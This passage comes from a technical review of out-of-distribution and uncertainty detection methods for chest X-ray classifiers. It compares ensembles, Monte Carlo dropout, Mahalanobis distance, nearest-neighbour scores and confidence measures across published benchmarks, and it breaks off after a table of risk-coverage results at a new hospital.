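The entropy of a finding with predicted probability $p$ is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0.19 bits at $p = 0.03$. A healthy chest X-ray with a probability of 0.03 for each of 14 findings therefore has an average entropy of 0.19 bits and no longer looks unusual. But averaging can hide a change in one finding. If the probability of pneumonia rises from 0.03 to 0.5 and the others stay the same, the average rises only to 0.25 bits. A knee X-ray also looks as certain as a healthy chest if the classifier gives every finding a probability of 0.03.

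### Several predictions for one image

A single network gives one probability and no indication of how much that number depends on chance events in training. A **deep ensemble** consists of several networks trained separately on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of images. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed it as a way to estimate uncertainty. Ideally, the networks agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere.

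**Monte Carlo dropout** gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same image many times, with different units off each time. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that the results approximate Bayesian inference, which averages over many plausible networks instead of relying on one. Using this method to detect shifts relies on the assumption that predictions vary more from run to run on shifted images.

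The simplest ensemble score is the maximum probability of the averaged prediction. A more detailed approach splits the uncertainty into two parts. If $p_m$ is the probability from network or run $m$ out of $M$, and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\left[h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)\right]}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

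*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the general form for any number of classes. The average entropy, or aleatoric uncertainty, is meant to capture ambiguity in the image itself, such as blur. The disagreement, or epistemic uncertainty, is meant to capture what the networks failed to learn. Its technical name is mutual information, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes as the drop in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters.

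The table shows three cases for one finding, in bits.

| Predicted probabilities | Average probability | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All networks give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 0.1 and half give 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All networks give 0.9 on a shifted image | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

An ensemble's average output is 0.5 both when every network gives 0.5 and when half give 0.1 and half give 0.9. In the first case, every prediction is uncertain because the image is ambiguous. In the second, each prediction is fairly confident but the networks disagree, which is visible only in their individual outputs. Five networks can't split evenly, but three outputs of 0.9 and two of 0.1 give a similar result, with a total entropy of 0.98 bits, of which 0.51 bits come from disagreement.

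In the last, dangerous case, the image comes from a new scanner, but every network makes the same prediction. The disagreement is therefore zero, and the total uncertainty is the same as for a familiar image with a prediction of 0.9. If the prediction is wrong, the error goes undetected.

Disagreement is also small whenever all the probabilities are low. If half the networks give a finding a probability of 1% and half give it 9%, the disagreement is only 0.03 bits, even though the probabilities differ by a factor of nine. This is common in chest X-rays because most findings are absent in most patients.

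*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions whether average entropy and disagreement are suitable measures of the two kinds of uncertainty, and whether total uncertainty is the sum of two such parts. *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) found that the two measures usually rise and fall together in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR. With many methods, though not deep ensembles, average entropy detected artificially altered images at least as well as disagreement. High disagreement is therefore weak evidence that an image is unusual rather than just hard to diagnose.

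### Distance from the training images

Feature-distance scores use the classifier's internal representation of an image, a list of numbers called features, rather than the classifier's confidence in its prediction. In a DenseNet-121, the last layer before the outputs has 1,024 features. The basic assumption is that a shifted image has features unlike those of the training images.

The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how unlike they are, taking into account how much each feature normally varies. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced it for neural networks. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, describe a version for chest X-rays:

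1. Choose a layer and run every training image through the network. At most layers, each feature is a small map of the image, so average each map to get a single number.
2. For each class $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of these feature lists and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. For a new image with features $z$, compute the squared distance to each class and keep the smallest:

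$$d_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (z-\mu_c), \qquad \text{score}(z) = \min_c d_c(z)$$

The detector flags images with high scores. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image one unit from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of $1^2/4 = 0.25$, while an image one unit away along the second has a squared distance of $1^2/0.25 = 4$, sixteen times as much. If the first feature tracks heart size, which differs greatly between patients, and the second tracks image contrast, which hardly varies on a single scanner, a one-unit difference in contrast is much more unusual than a one-unit difference in heart size. The method could therefore in principle notice a new scanner. However, a squared distance of 4 is not extreme, since about 5% of familiar images lie beyond 6 if both features follow a bell curve.

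The method assumes that the features of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that real features often violate this assumption because the length of the feature vector varies too much between images. They divide each vector by its length before computing anything else, which improved detection on photographs.

Multi-label data cause a further problem, because a patient with pneumonia and an effusion belongs to two classes. Anthony and Kamnitsas avoided this by training on two-way tasks, such as effusion against no effusion. Rare findings may also have too few images for the formula to work. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix computed from fewer than about a thousand images has no inverse, which the formula requires. The original method makes this less likely by pooling all classes into one covariance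 matrix per layer.

The choice of layer also matters. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and texture, and late layers to patterns that help with the diagnosis. Researchers commonly use the last hidden layer, but Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the best layer depended on the type of change and the last was often a poor choice. The original method combines the scores from many layers, with weights fitted on examples of shifted images. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead rescale each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on the training images, then divide the network into four sections and build a detector for each.

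*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes a **relative Mahalanobis distance**. It subtracts the distance $d_0$ to a single cloud fitted to all the training images, regardless of class:

$$\text{score}(z) = \min_c \left[d_c(z) - d_0(z)\right]$$

The paper uses "near" to mean images similar in content to the training data, such as those of an unseen class. Features that do not distinguish between classes add about the same amount to both distances, so they cancel out. This may be a drawback for detecting scanner changes. Suppose contrast has a variance of 0.25 both within each class and over all the training images. One unit of extra contrast then adds 4 to both $d_c$ and $d_0$, so the relative score does not change. In the 2024 study by Anthony and Kamnitsas, where the shift was a ruler or annotation on the image, the relative version did worse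 than the ordinary one in all four comparisons.

**Nearest-neighbour** scores drop the assumption about the shape of the cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each feature list to length one, measures the ordinary straight-line distance from the new image to every training image, and takes the $k$-th smallest:

$$\text{score}(x) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z^* = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

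Here $\phi(x)$ is the feature list from the last hidden layer and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training image. Setting $k$ above 1 keeps one odd training image from making a new image look familiar. The method needs no class labels, so it can handle patients with several findings. It assumes only that shifted images land where training images are sparse. The detector must store the training images' features, which for 100,000 images with 1,024 features each take up about 400 megabytes. These data are derived from patients, so a vendor may not want to share them. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the means and covariances.

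To build a **binary classifier on the features**, developers collect familiar and unusual images, compute their features, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest version outputs $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)})$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, found this type of classifier the most accurate method on average across three kinds of medical image, though it too failed on images close to the training data.

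A classifier trained on examples of unusual images relies on future shifts resembling those examples. So do some methods that look quite different. In one version of the energy score, Liu and colleagues retrain the network to give unusual images a high energy. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a binary classifier that separates the familiar training images from the unusual ones. If the unusual images are photographs of animals, the training does not teach the network to recognise images from an unfamiliar X-ray machine.

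### What each method needs

A hospital that buys a finished classifier may have no access to its training images or inner layers, and this rules out several methods.

| Method | Needed besides the classifier's outputs | Retraining | Examples of shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, entropy, maximum logit, energy | Logits, for the last two (sigmoid probabilities can be converted back) | No | No |
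| ODIN | Gradients | No | Yes, as first published |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout, and many runs per image | Only if the network had no dropout | No |
| Deep ensemble | All the training images and labels | Yes, several networks | No |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary or relative | Inner layers, and means and covariances from the training images | No | Only to weight layers or tune a nudge |
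| Nearest neighbours | Inner layers, and features of the training images | No | No |
| Binary classifier on features | Inner layers, and features of familiar images | Only the small extra classifier | Yes |

The last column also affects how to read published results. To tune ODIN, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from each unusual dataset, then tested on the rest of that dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but a hospital that doesn't know what change to expect has no such images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses $\varepsilon$ using only familiar images.

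### Setting a threshold without the new hospital's images

Developers can set a threshold using only images from the training hospital. They score images from patients left out of training and put the threshold where it flags a chosen share of them, often 5%. With 2,000 images and a score that is high for unusual images, a 5% threshold lies between the 100th and 101st highest scores. For a score that is low for unusual images, such as the maximum probability, they count from the lowest score instead. Liu and colleagues use this approach, as do Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies it to nearest neighbours. It computes the $k$-th neighbour distance for every image in a reference set and sets the threshold so that the chosen share of distances lies above it.

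The images used to set the threshold should come from patients the network has not seen. A network fits its training images closely, so a detector tends to score them as more familiar than new images from the same hospital. A threshold based on training images would therefore cause more false alarms than planned.

A threshold is also less reliable when it is set using fewer held-out images. With 200, a threshold meant to flag 5% of images could easily flag from 2% to 8% of later ones, even if nothing changes. With 2,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

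This procedure sets only the false alarm rate at the training hospital. The share of shifted images that the detector will catch remains unknown, because it depends on how far the new scores move. The new hospital cannot solve this by resetting the threshold on its own first images, because the detector would then flag 5% of them however different they were from the training data.

Using several detectors makes false alarms more frequent if an alarm from any of them counts. If each of the four network sections in Anthony and Kamnitsas's design has a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images, together they could flag up to 20%. Separate 5% thresholds for 14 findings would flag about half of all familiar images if the scores were independent, but they are not, so the real figure would be lower. To guarantee a combined limit of 5%, developers must allow each finding only 0.36% (5% divided by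 14). With 2,000 held-out images, that leaves about seven to determine each threshold.

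## Which unusual chest X-rays do the detectors catch?

Researchers test a detector by comparing its scores on images they know to be unusual with its scores on ordinary ones. Many of these tests use images of hands and knees, side views, children, pacemakers or diseases missing from the training data, rather than images from a new hospital. Shift-detection AUROCs range from almost 1 for hands and knees down to chance, or slightly below it, for unseen diseases, and the same detector can perform near both ends of that range.

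### Hands, knees and other wrong images

X-rays of the wrong body part can reach a chest classifier through clerical errors. Wollek and colleagues give the example of a patient who has several body parts X-rayed and whose images get mixed up. They trained a DenseNet-121 with a "no finding" output on ChestX-ray14, then compared 22,433 ordinary test images with 3,860 images from each of three other collections. IRMA covers many parts of the body (they removed the chest X-rays), MURA covers arms and shoulders, and Bone Age contains X-rays of children's hands. The table shows the AUROC for shift detection.

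| Score | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.726 |
| MaxEnergy | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Wollek and colleagues' method, trained with photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.913 |
| The same, trained with photographs and IRMA images | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The two output-based scores did poorly, even though the "no finding" output lets a healthy chest score high. Wollek and colleagues think that the network's outputs are conditional on the image being a chest, because it was trained only on chests. A hand shows no lung disease, so a high "no finding" output for a hand would not be surprising. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses features from the last hidden layer, rarely failed, so those features evidently kept more information about the type of image.

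Their own method did best, but its performance depends on the examples used to train it. When they trained it only on images of children's hands, it separated other hand images from chest X-rays perfectly but scored only 0.71 on IRMA's mix of body parts. The variety of the examples mattered more than their number, and about 3,000 images, half of them photographs and half IRMA X-rays, were enough to reach the 0.999, while the classifier's mean diagnostic AUROC stayed at about 0.83. With some 218,000 photographs, more than the number of chest X-rays, that AUROC fell to 0.80.

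The Mahalanobis distance needs no examples of wrong images, and it had already worked well in an earlier study. In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 to detect emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue, on 38,353 frontal views from ChestX-ray14. They measured each new image's distance from the training images as a whole, ignoring the diagnosis. The unusual images were 14,821 X-rays from their own institute, which included other body parts, side views, and frontal views that were very noisy or missed much of the lungs. At a middle layer, the distance had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the maximum class probability. Only about 2% of the training images had emphysema, which may have made the maximum class probability less useful, because a network trained on so few cases will probably assign a high probability of no emphysema even to an X-ray of a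 leg.

All the ordinary images in that test came from the NIH and all the unusual ones from the Netherlands, so the detector may have responded partly to the hospital, as Çallı and colleagues acknowledge. This is mainly a problem for the poor frontal views, because the result doesn't show whether the detector flagged them for their noise or their hospital. Staff would want to reject X-rays of legs and heads wherever they came from.

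Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, built a simpler detector. They trained a network to separate healthy from abnormal NIH chest X-rays and averaged the features of the training images into one reference list. The detector scores a new image by the cosine of the angle between its features and this reference, and flags the image if its score is more than three standard deviations from the training images' average score. It flagged 98.4% of CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone images and 0.9% of ordinary chest X-rays. At that rate, a department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would get about two false alarms daily.

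*Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) gives a lower AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance on IRMA, 0.807 against Wollek and colleagues' 0.973. The choice of network, layer or comparison images may explain the difference. Still, several quite different methods now catch nearly all grossly wrong images, so a hospital has little reason to run a chest classifier without one of them.

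### Side views

Side views of the chest, which show the same organs as a frontal X-ray from a different angle, were the hardest unusual images for Çallı and colleagues' detector. It caught about 90% of them. At a threshold that caught 99% of all the unusual images, the only ones it missed were side views.

Karimi and colleagues studied this problem within one hospital, using frontal and side views from MIMIC-CXR, so differences between hospitals cannot explain their results. They trained a generative adversarial network on frontal views. In this method, one network produces artificial X-rays while another learns to tell them from real ones. The first network could therefore produce only frontal views. For each new image, the team searched for the closest artificial image and flagged the new image if a statistical test found a significant mismatch between the two.

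At the best setting, this method flagged 95% of side views with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 97.5%. Accuracy at the other four settings ranged from 82.5% to 94%, and a developer would need some side views to find the best setting. The task is also fairly easy. A standard edge-detection program, which only traces outlines, reached 83%, and a comparison of brightness histograms reached 73.5%. The generative network is also separate from any diagnostic classifier, so these results do not show that a classifier's own confidence would drop on a side view.

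### Children's X-rays

Most public chest X-ray datasets consist largely of X-rays of adults. *From Adults to Children* (2026), which compares older and newer chest X-ray models, reports that children differ from adults in anatomy, in which diseases are common and in how some findings look. It also cites earlier studies in which models trained on adults were substantially less accurate on children. A detector that flagged children's X-rays would therefore be useful.

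Zamzmi and colleagues' detector flagged 85.4% of children's X-rays and correctly passed 85.1% of adult ones. It performed much better on bone and CT images. If ten of a department's 200 daily chest X-rays were of children, the detector would flag eight or nine of those and about 28 of the adult X-rays, so roughly three in four flags would be false.

It is also unclear whether the detector responded to age. The adult images came from the NIH and the children's from a separate public dataset. When Zamzmi and colleagues ran the detector on PadChest, whose patients are mostly adults, it flagged 85.2% of the images, almost exactly the same share as for the children. A change of dataset alone can apparently produce as many flags as a change of dataset and age together. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as evidence of a demographic change, because the site or the imaging technique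 may be the cause.

The false alarm rate also varies oddly between tests. The team report that the detector passes 99.1% of ordinary images in the test with bone and CT images, 85.1% in the test with children and 82.6% in the test with PadChest. With a fixed threshold and the same NIH test images, this share should not depend on the unusual images. Something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps the sample of ordinary images or the detector itself, so their results are not strictly comparable.

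In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) report the best recent figures for children. They compared several scores on adult and children's chest X-rays, using features from a general-purpose image network that they had not trained on X-rays.

| Score | AUROC for shift detection, adults against children |
|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.716 |
| ODIN | 0.716 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 |
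| Mahalanobis++ (feature vectors scaled to equal length) | 0.931 |
| MaRS | 0.940 |

MaRS first trains a small network to compress and rebuild the features of familiar images. It then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the rebuilding errors, so an error counts for more in a direction where familiar images are nearly always rebuilt well. MaRS gains less than 0.01 over Mahalanobis++. The gap between the feature-distance scores and the softmax is more than twenty times as large as that gain, and it is in the same direction as in the results for hands and knees.

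These adults and children also came from different datasets, so 0.94 may overstate how well the scores separate children from adults at a single hospital. The features did not come from a working diagnostic classifier. The experiment shows that the images differ, as expected, but it does not show whether a particular classifier would diagnose the children less accurately.

### Diseases the classifier has never seen

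Back in 2020, Cao and colleagues had put many detectors through tests of increasing difficulty. They grouped unusual images by how they might reach a classifier:

- **Unrelated images**, such as photographs, handwritten digits or X-rays of a wrist.
- **Incorrectly prepared images**, such as a side view given to a classifier for frontal views. They put children's X-rays in this group too.
- **Images missing from the training data because of how its creators selected them**, such as those of an unseen disease.

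The main chest X-ray test used a DenseNet-121 trained on frontal NIH images to recognise ten of the 14 findings. The other four, cardiomegaly, nodule, mass and pneumothorax, served as unseen diseases. A second test did the same with side views from PadChest, and two more used photographs of the retina and microscope slides of tissue. The detectors included maximum probability, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and a binary classifier on the features. Others used a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images and should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

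Cao and colleagues tuned each detector on some datasets of unusual images and tested it on others, which is the most useful part of their design. Many studies, including Liang and colleagues' work on ODIN, tune and test a detector on parts of the same unusual dataset. For the chest X-ray tests, Cao and colleagues divided the unrelated images into 14 groups, tuned each detector on three groups chosen at random and tested it on the other eleven. The other two categories had four groups each, one for tuning and three for testing. The researchers ran ten trials with new samples. Each test had equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

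Many detectors did well on unrelated and incorrectly prepared images, but no detector was significantly more accurate than chance on unseen diseases in either chest X-ray test. When Cao and colleagues plotted the images by the autoencoder's features, unrelated and incorrectly prepared images formed separate clusters, while images of unseen diseases were scattered among the ordinary ones. This is anatomically plausible, because a chest with a nodule has the same ribs, heart and diaphragm as one without, and the nodule may cover a tiny part of the image.

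The detectors' success in the test with side views is more convincing than their success in the test with frontal NIH images. In the NIH test, every incorrectly prepared image came from PadChest, so a detector could have succeeded by recognising the change of hospital. In the side-view test, both the ordinary and the incorrectly prepared images came from PadChest, and many detectors still did well. This is good evidence that they can recognise a wrong view even when the hospital stays the same.

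The failure on unseen diseases may partly reflect how the detectors were tested. A detector tuned on nodules had to recognise an enlarged heart, which has little in common with a nodule. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so a detector could rank the unseen diseases somewhat above ordinary images and still score near 50% if its threshold was badly placed. But a hospital would face the same difficulty, since it cannot tune a threshold on a disease it has not thought of.

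### Fractures and pneumonia on CheXpert

In 2021, Berger and colleagues compared detection methods on CheXpert, using AUROC instead of accuracy. They first ran each method on a standard computer vision test, in which a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles receives pictures of house numbers. They then trained two chest X-ray classifiers, using only X-rays from Stanford for training and testing. One classifier distinguished cardiomegaly from pneumothorax, and the unusual images in its test showed fractures. The other distinguished lung opacity, a general term for whitish areas in the lung, from pleural effusion, and the unusual images in its test showed fractures or pneumonia.

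| Score | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranked best in the first column and worst in the second. Berger and colleagues wondered whether the very large number of features in their chest X-ray network caused this, but reducing it made the results slightly worse. Overlap between the classes, visible in a plot of the features, seems a better explanation. The different kinds of photograph formed separate clusters, with the house numbers elsewhere, but the two chest diseases overlapped, and the fractures lay largely in the same region. Distance measures are little help in detecting an unusual image whose features lie in the middle of the training data.

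Two scores in the last column are below 0.5, so the classifier tended to be more confident about the unseen diseases than about the ones it was trained on. The choice of diseases may partly explain this. Pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity, so a classifier that can only answer opacity or effusion can confidently pick opacity and, in a sense, be right. The classifier also had low confidence on the diseases it was trained on, where its accuracy was 76%. Averaging several such networks did not help, and Monte Carlo dropout reached only 0.519.

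ODIN was the exception, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86, and Berger and colleagues recommended it as consistently beneficial. Its success came from the small changes it makes to the pixels. With the temperature alone, its AUROCs were 0.678 and 0.444, no better than the plain softmax. Later results have been much less favourable. In Di Salvo and colleagues' comparison of adults and children, ODIN with its default settings did no better than the maximum class probability. It has also done only moderately well on pacemakers, even with settings chosen on images of pacemakers. The high AUROCs now look specific to Berger and colleagues' experiment, and a hospital should not expect them elsewhere.

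### Pacemakers and unseen sex

Radiologists can easily see a pacemaker on an X-ray, as a metal box under the skin with wires leading to the heart. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested whether detectors also catch it. They labelled half of CheXpert's frontal images by hand, because the dataset's own label groups pacemakers with tubes and other devices. They then trained networks to recognise pleural effusion in patients without any device and tested the detectors on patients with pacemakers. In a second experiment, they trained on men and tested on women, using only patients without devices. The table gives the shift-detection AUROCs for a ResNet18, one of their two network designs.

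| Score | Unseen pacemakers | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Deep ensemble of three networks | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| ODIN, tuned on the unusual images | 0.661 | 0.604 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers added together | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers except the last hidden one | 0.714 | 0.703 |
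| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer was barely better than chance at detecting pacemakers, although Wollek and colleagues had measured 0.982 at that layer for hands and other body parts. Leaving the layer out of the sum improved the result, probably because a pacemaker has little to do with diagnosing an effusion.

The best layer also changed with the target. It was the 51st of the network's small processing steps for pacemakers and the 44th for women. Anthony and Kamnitsas had found the same pattern with artificial marks. When they pasted a grey square onto X-rays, the early layers detected it best, and larger squares were easier to detect than small ones. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Weights that combined the layers well for the square made detection of the ring worse, and vice versa. Tuning a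 detector on one kind of unusual X-ray may therefore make it worse at detecting another.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested a system of four detectors, one for each section of the network. When they chose its thresholds using the X-rays with pacemakers and those of women, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of unusual and ordinary images classified correctly) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for a single weighted sum. They present this as an upper limit, since no hospital could choose its thresholds that way. The 0.751 in the table has the same weakness, because they picked the best layer after seeing the results.

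The softmax can miss a clearly visible object because the object can make the classifier more confident. In 2024, Anthony and Kamnitsas found this in some skin photographs with rulers and breast ultrasound images with written annotations, by running the classifier on each image with the object present and with it painted out by hand. The object may have resembled a pattern that the network had learned to associate with a diagnosis. The maximum class probability detected the objects with AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.56, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 for the Mahalanobis distance at an early layer. However, the maximum class probability was better at identifying wrong diagnoses, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.66, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 for the distance. Although these were not chest X-rays, the results show that a score can be good at finding unusual images but poor at finding errors.

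Detectors have since become better at catching pacemakers. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a cardiomegaly classifier on 23,345 CheXpert images without devices and tested detectors on 1,000 images with pacemakers and 1,000 without. The older scores did about as badly as before, with 0.634 for the maximum class probability and 0.555 for the Mahalanobis distance. CIDER, which trains the classifier to cluster each class tightly and keep the classes apart, reached 0.777, and their own method reached 0.839.

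DIsoN trains a new network for every image it checks. The network learns to tell that image from the training images, and the number of training rounds it needs is the score. An unusual image, such as one with a pacemaker, should be easy to tell apart and so need few rounds. The best version compares the image only with training images that have the diagnosis the classifier predicted for it, so that the disease itself does not make the image easy to separate. The hospital and the developer exchange only the network's weights, so the training images never leave the developer. This avoids one of the main obstacles to nearest-neighbour methods.

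The detector still misses many unusual X-rays. Wagner and colleagues report a false positive rate of 60.5% at a true positive rate of 95%. If ordinary images count as the positives, as is usual, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary X-rays would also accept about 60% of those with pacemakers. The detector takes between 40 seconds and four minutes per image, depending on the dataset. At four minutes each, a day's load of 200 chest X-rays would take more than 13 hours on one machine.

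A pacemaker is an obvious object, and all these images came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals don't confound this result as they do the results for children. Even so, the detector's AUROC of 0.839 is well below what the same field of detectors achieves on X-rays of hands and knees. These figures don't measure whether the diagnosis of an enlarged heart is less accurate in patients with pacemakers.

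### Why ensembles do well on damaged images

In the tests on fractures and pacemakers, a deep ensemble was at best slightly better than a single network. Baur and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in 2025, after comparing 13 methods of estimating uncertainty on MIMIC-CXR with a small ResNet and a small vision transformer. They made the unusual images by damaging X-rays from the same dataset with random noise, motion blur, darkened corners, blacked-out patches and similar alterations.

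The AUROC for detecting the damaged images ranged from 0.55 to 0.99, depending on the method. Deep ensembles and shallow ensembles, which have several sets of outputs on top of one shared network, were among the best methods and the only two above 0.9 with the vision transformer. With the ResNet, SWAG and evidential deep learning also passed 0.9. SWAG samples several networks from the weights visited during training, and evidential deep learning trains one network to output its own uncertainty. Baur and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the most reliable choice across tasks.

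Every image in the experiment came from Boston, so the result is not evidence that an ensemble will notice a new hospital. The team also made the damage severe enough to lower the classifier's diagnostic AUROC by about 20%, a larger drop than in most of the moves between hospitals that Pooch and colleagues measured. An X-ray from another hospital is normally sharp, complete and properly exposed, even if its contrast or resolution differs.

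Disagreement between networks also depends on how an image differs from the training data. Blur and blacked-out patches remove some of the evidence for a diagnosis, and networks with different starting weights may then disagree about what the image shows. A new scanner could change every image in the same way and lead all the networks to the same mistake, so there would be little disagreement to flag.

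The scoring may explain part of the contrast with the earlier tests. Berger and colleagues used the maximum probability of the averaged prediction, as did Anthony and Kamnitsas. Baur and colleagues computed total uncertainty, average entropy and disagreement for each method and reported whichever worked best, a choice a hospital could not make in advance. But the type of image probably matters more, since the ensembles scored over 0.9 on damaged X-rays, about 0.6 on pacemakers and below 0.5 on the mixture of fractures and pneumonia.

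Baur and colleagues also measured failure detection on MIMIC-CXR. Most methods, including the ensembles, detected wrong predictions with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75. So an ensemble that detects blurred X-rays almost perfectly can be only moderately good at detecting its own errors, even on X-rays from the hospital where it was trained.

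## Do confidence scores catch the errors made at a new hospital?

A hospital can tolerate a classifier that makes more errors if those errors come with low confidence, because staff can pass the doubtful X-rays to a radiologist. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested whether this works when the images come from a hospital the classifier has never seen. None of the nine confidence scores they compared reliably prevented silent failures, which are errors that the confidence score does not flag.

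The researchers pooled CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, kept only the classes that all three share, and trained a DenseNet-121. In one experiment they held ChestX-ray14 out of training and used it as the new hospital, and in the other they held out CheXpert. They call both changes acquisition shifts, but each is a full site shift. For comparison, they also tested on unaltered images from the training sources and on images they had damaged with blur, noise, distortion or a change of brightness.

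The scores included the maximum softmax probability, entropy and several versions of Monte Carlo dropout. Three other methods train a network to estimate reliability. ConfidNet adds a network that predicts the probability the classifier gave to the true class, Deep Gamblers lets the classifier abstain, and DeVries and Taylor's method learns a separate confidence output. Bungert and colleagues did not test deep ensembles or the Mahalanobis distance.

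### Measuring what slips through

Their measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions that the hospital accepts, starting with the most confident, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. AURC averages the risk over every possible cut-off. For $n$ predictions,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{errors among the } i \text{ most confident predictions}}{i}$$

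Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and only the third most confident is wrong. If the hospital accepts only the one or two most confident predictions, the risk, meaning the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, is 0. If it accepts the top three, four or five, the risk is 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5. The five risks average 0.157, or 15.7%. The table compares this case with three others. Failure-detection AUROC is the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one.

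| Predictions, most confident first | Errors | Failure-detection AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, right, wrong | 1 | 1 | 4.0% |
| right, right, wrong, right, right | 1 | 0.5 | 15.7% |
| wrong, right, right, right, right | 1 | 0 | 45.7% |
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 2 | 1 | 13.0% |

AURC rises when the classifier makes more errors and also when the confidence score ranks them badly. A classifier whose two errors are its two least confident predictions gets a better AURC than one with a single error in the middle of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls AURC the most common measure of its kind. Combining the two effects makes some sense for a hospital, since undetected errors harm patients whatever the reason, but it makes AURC less helpful for judging the confidence score on its own.

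### The scores at a new hospital

The table gives the chest X-ray results of Bungert and colleagues as AURC in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Lower is better.

| Score | No shift | Damaged images | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Entropy | 15.5 | 18.9 | 23.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, maximum probability | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 15.1 | 18.2 | 22.7 |
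| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| Deep Gamblers with Monte Carlo dropout | 14.4 | 19.0 | 24.4 |
| Deep Gamblers, own score | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |

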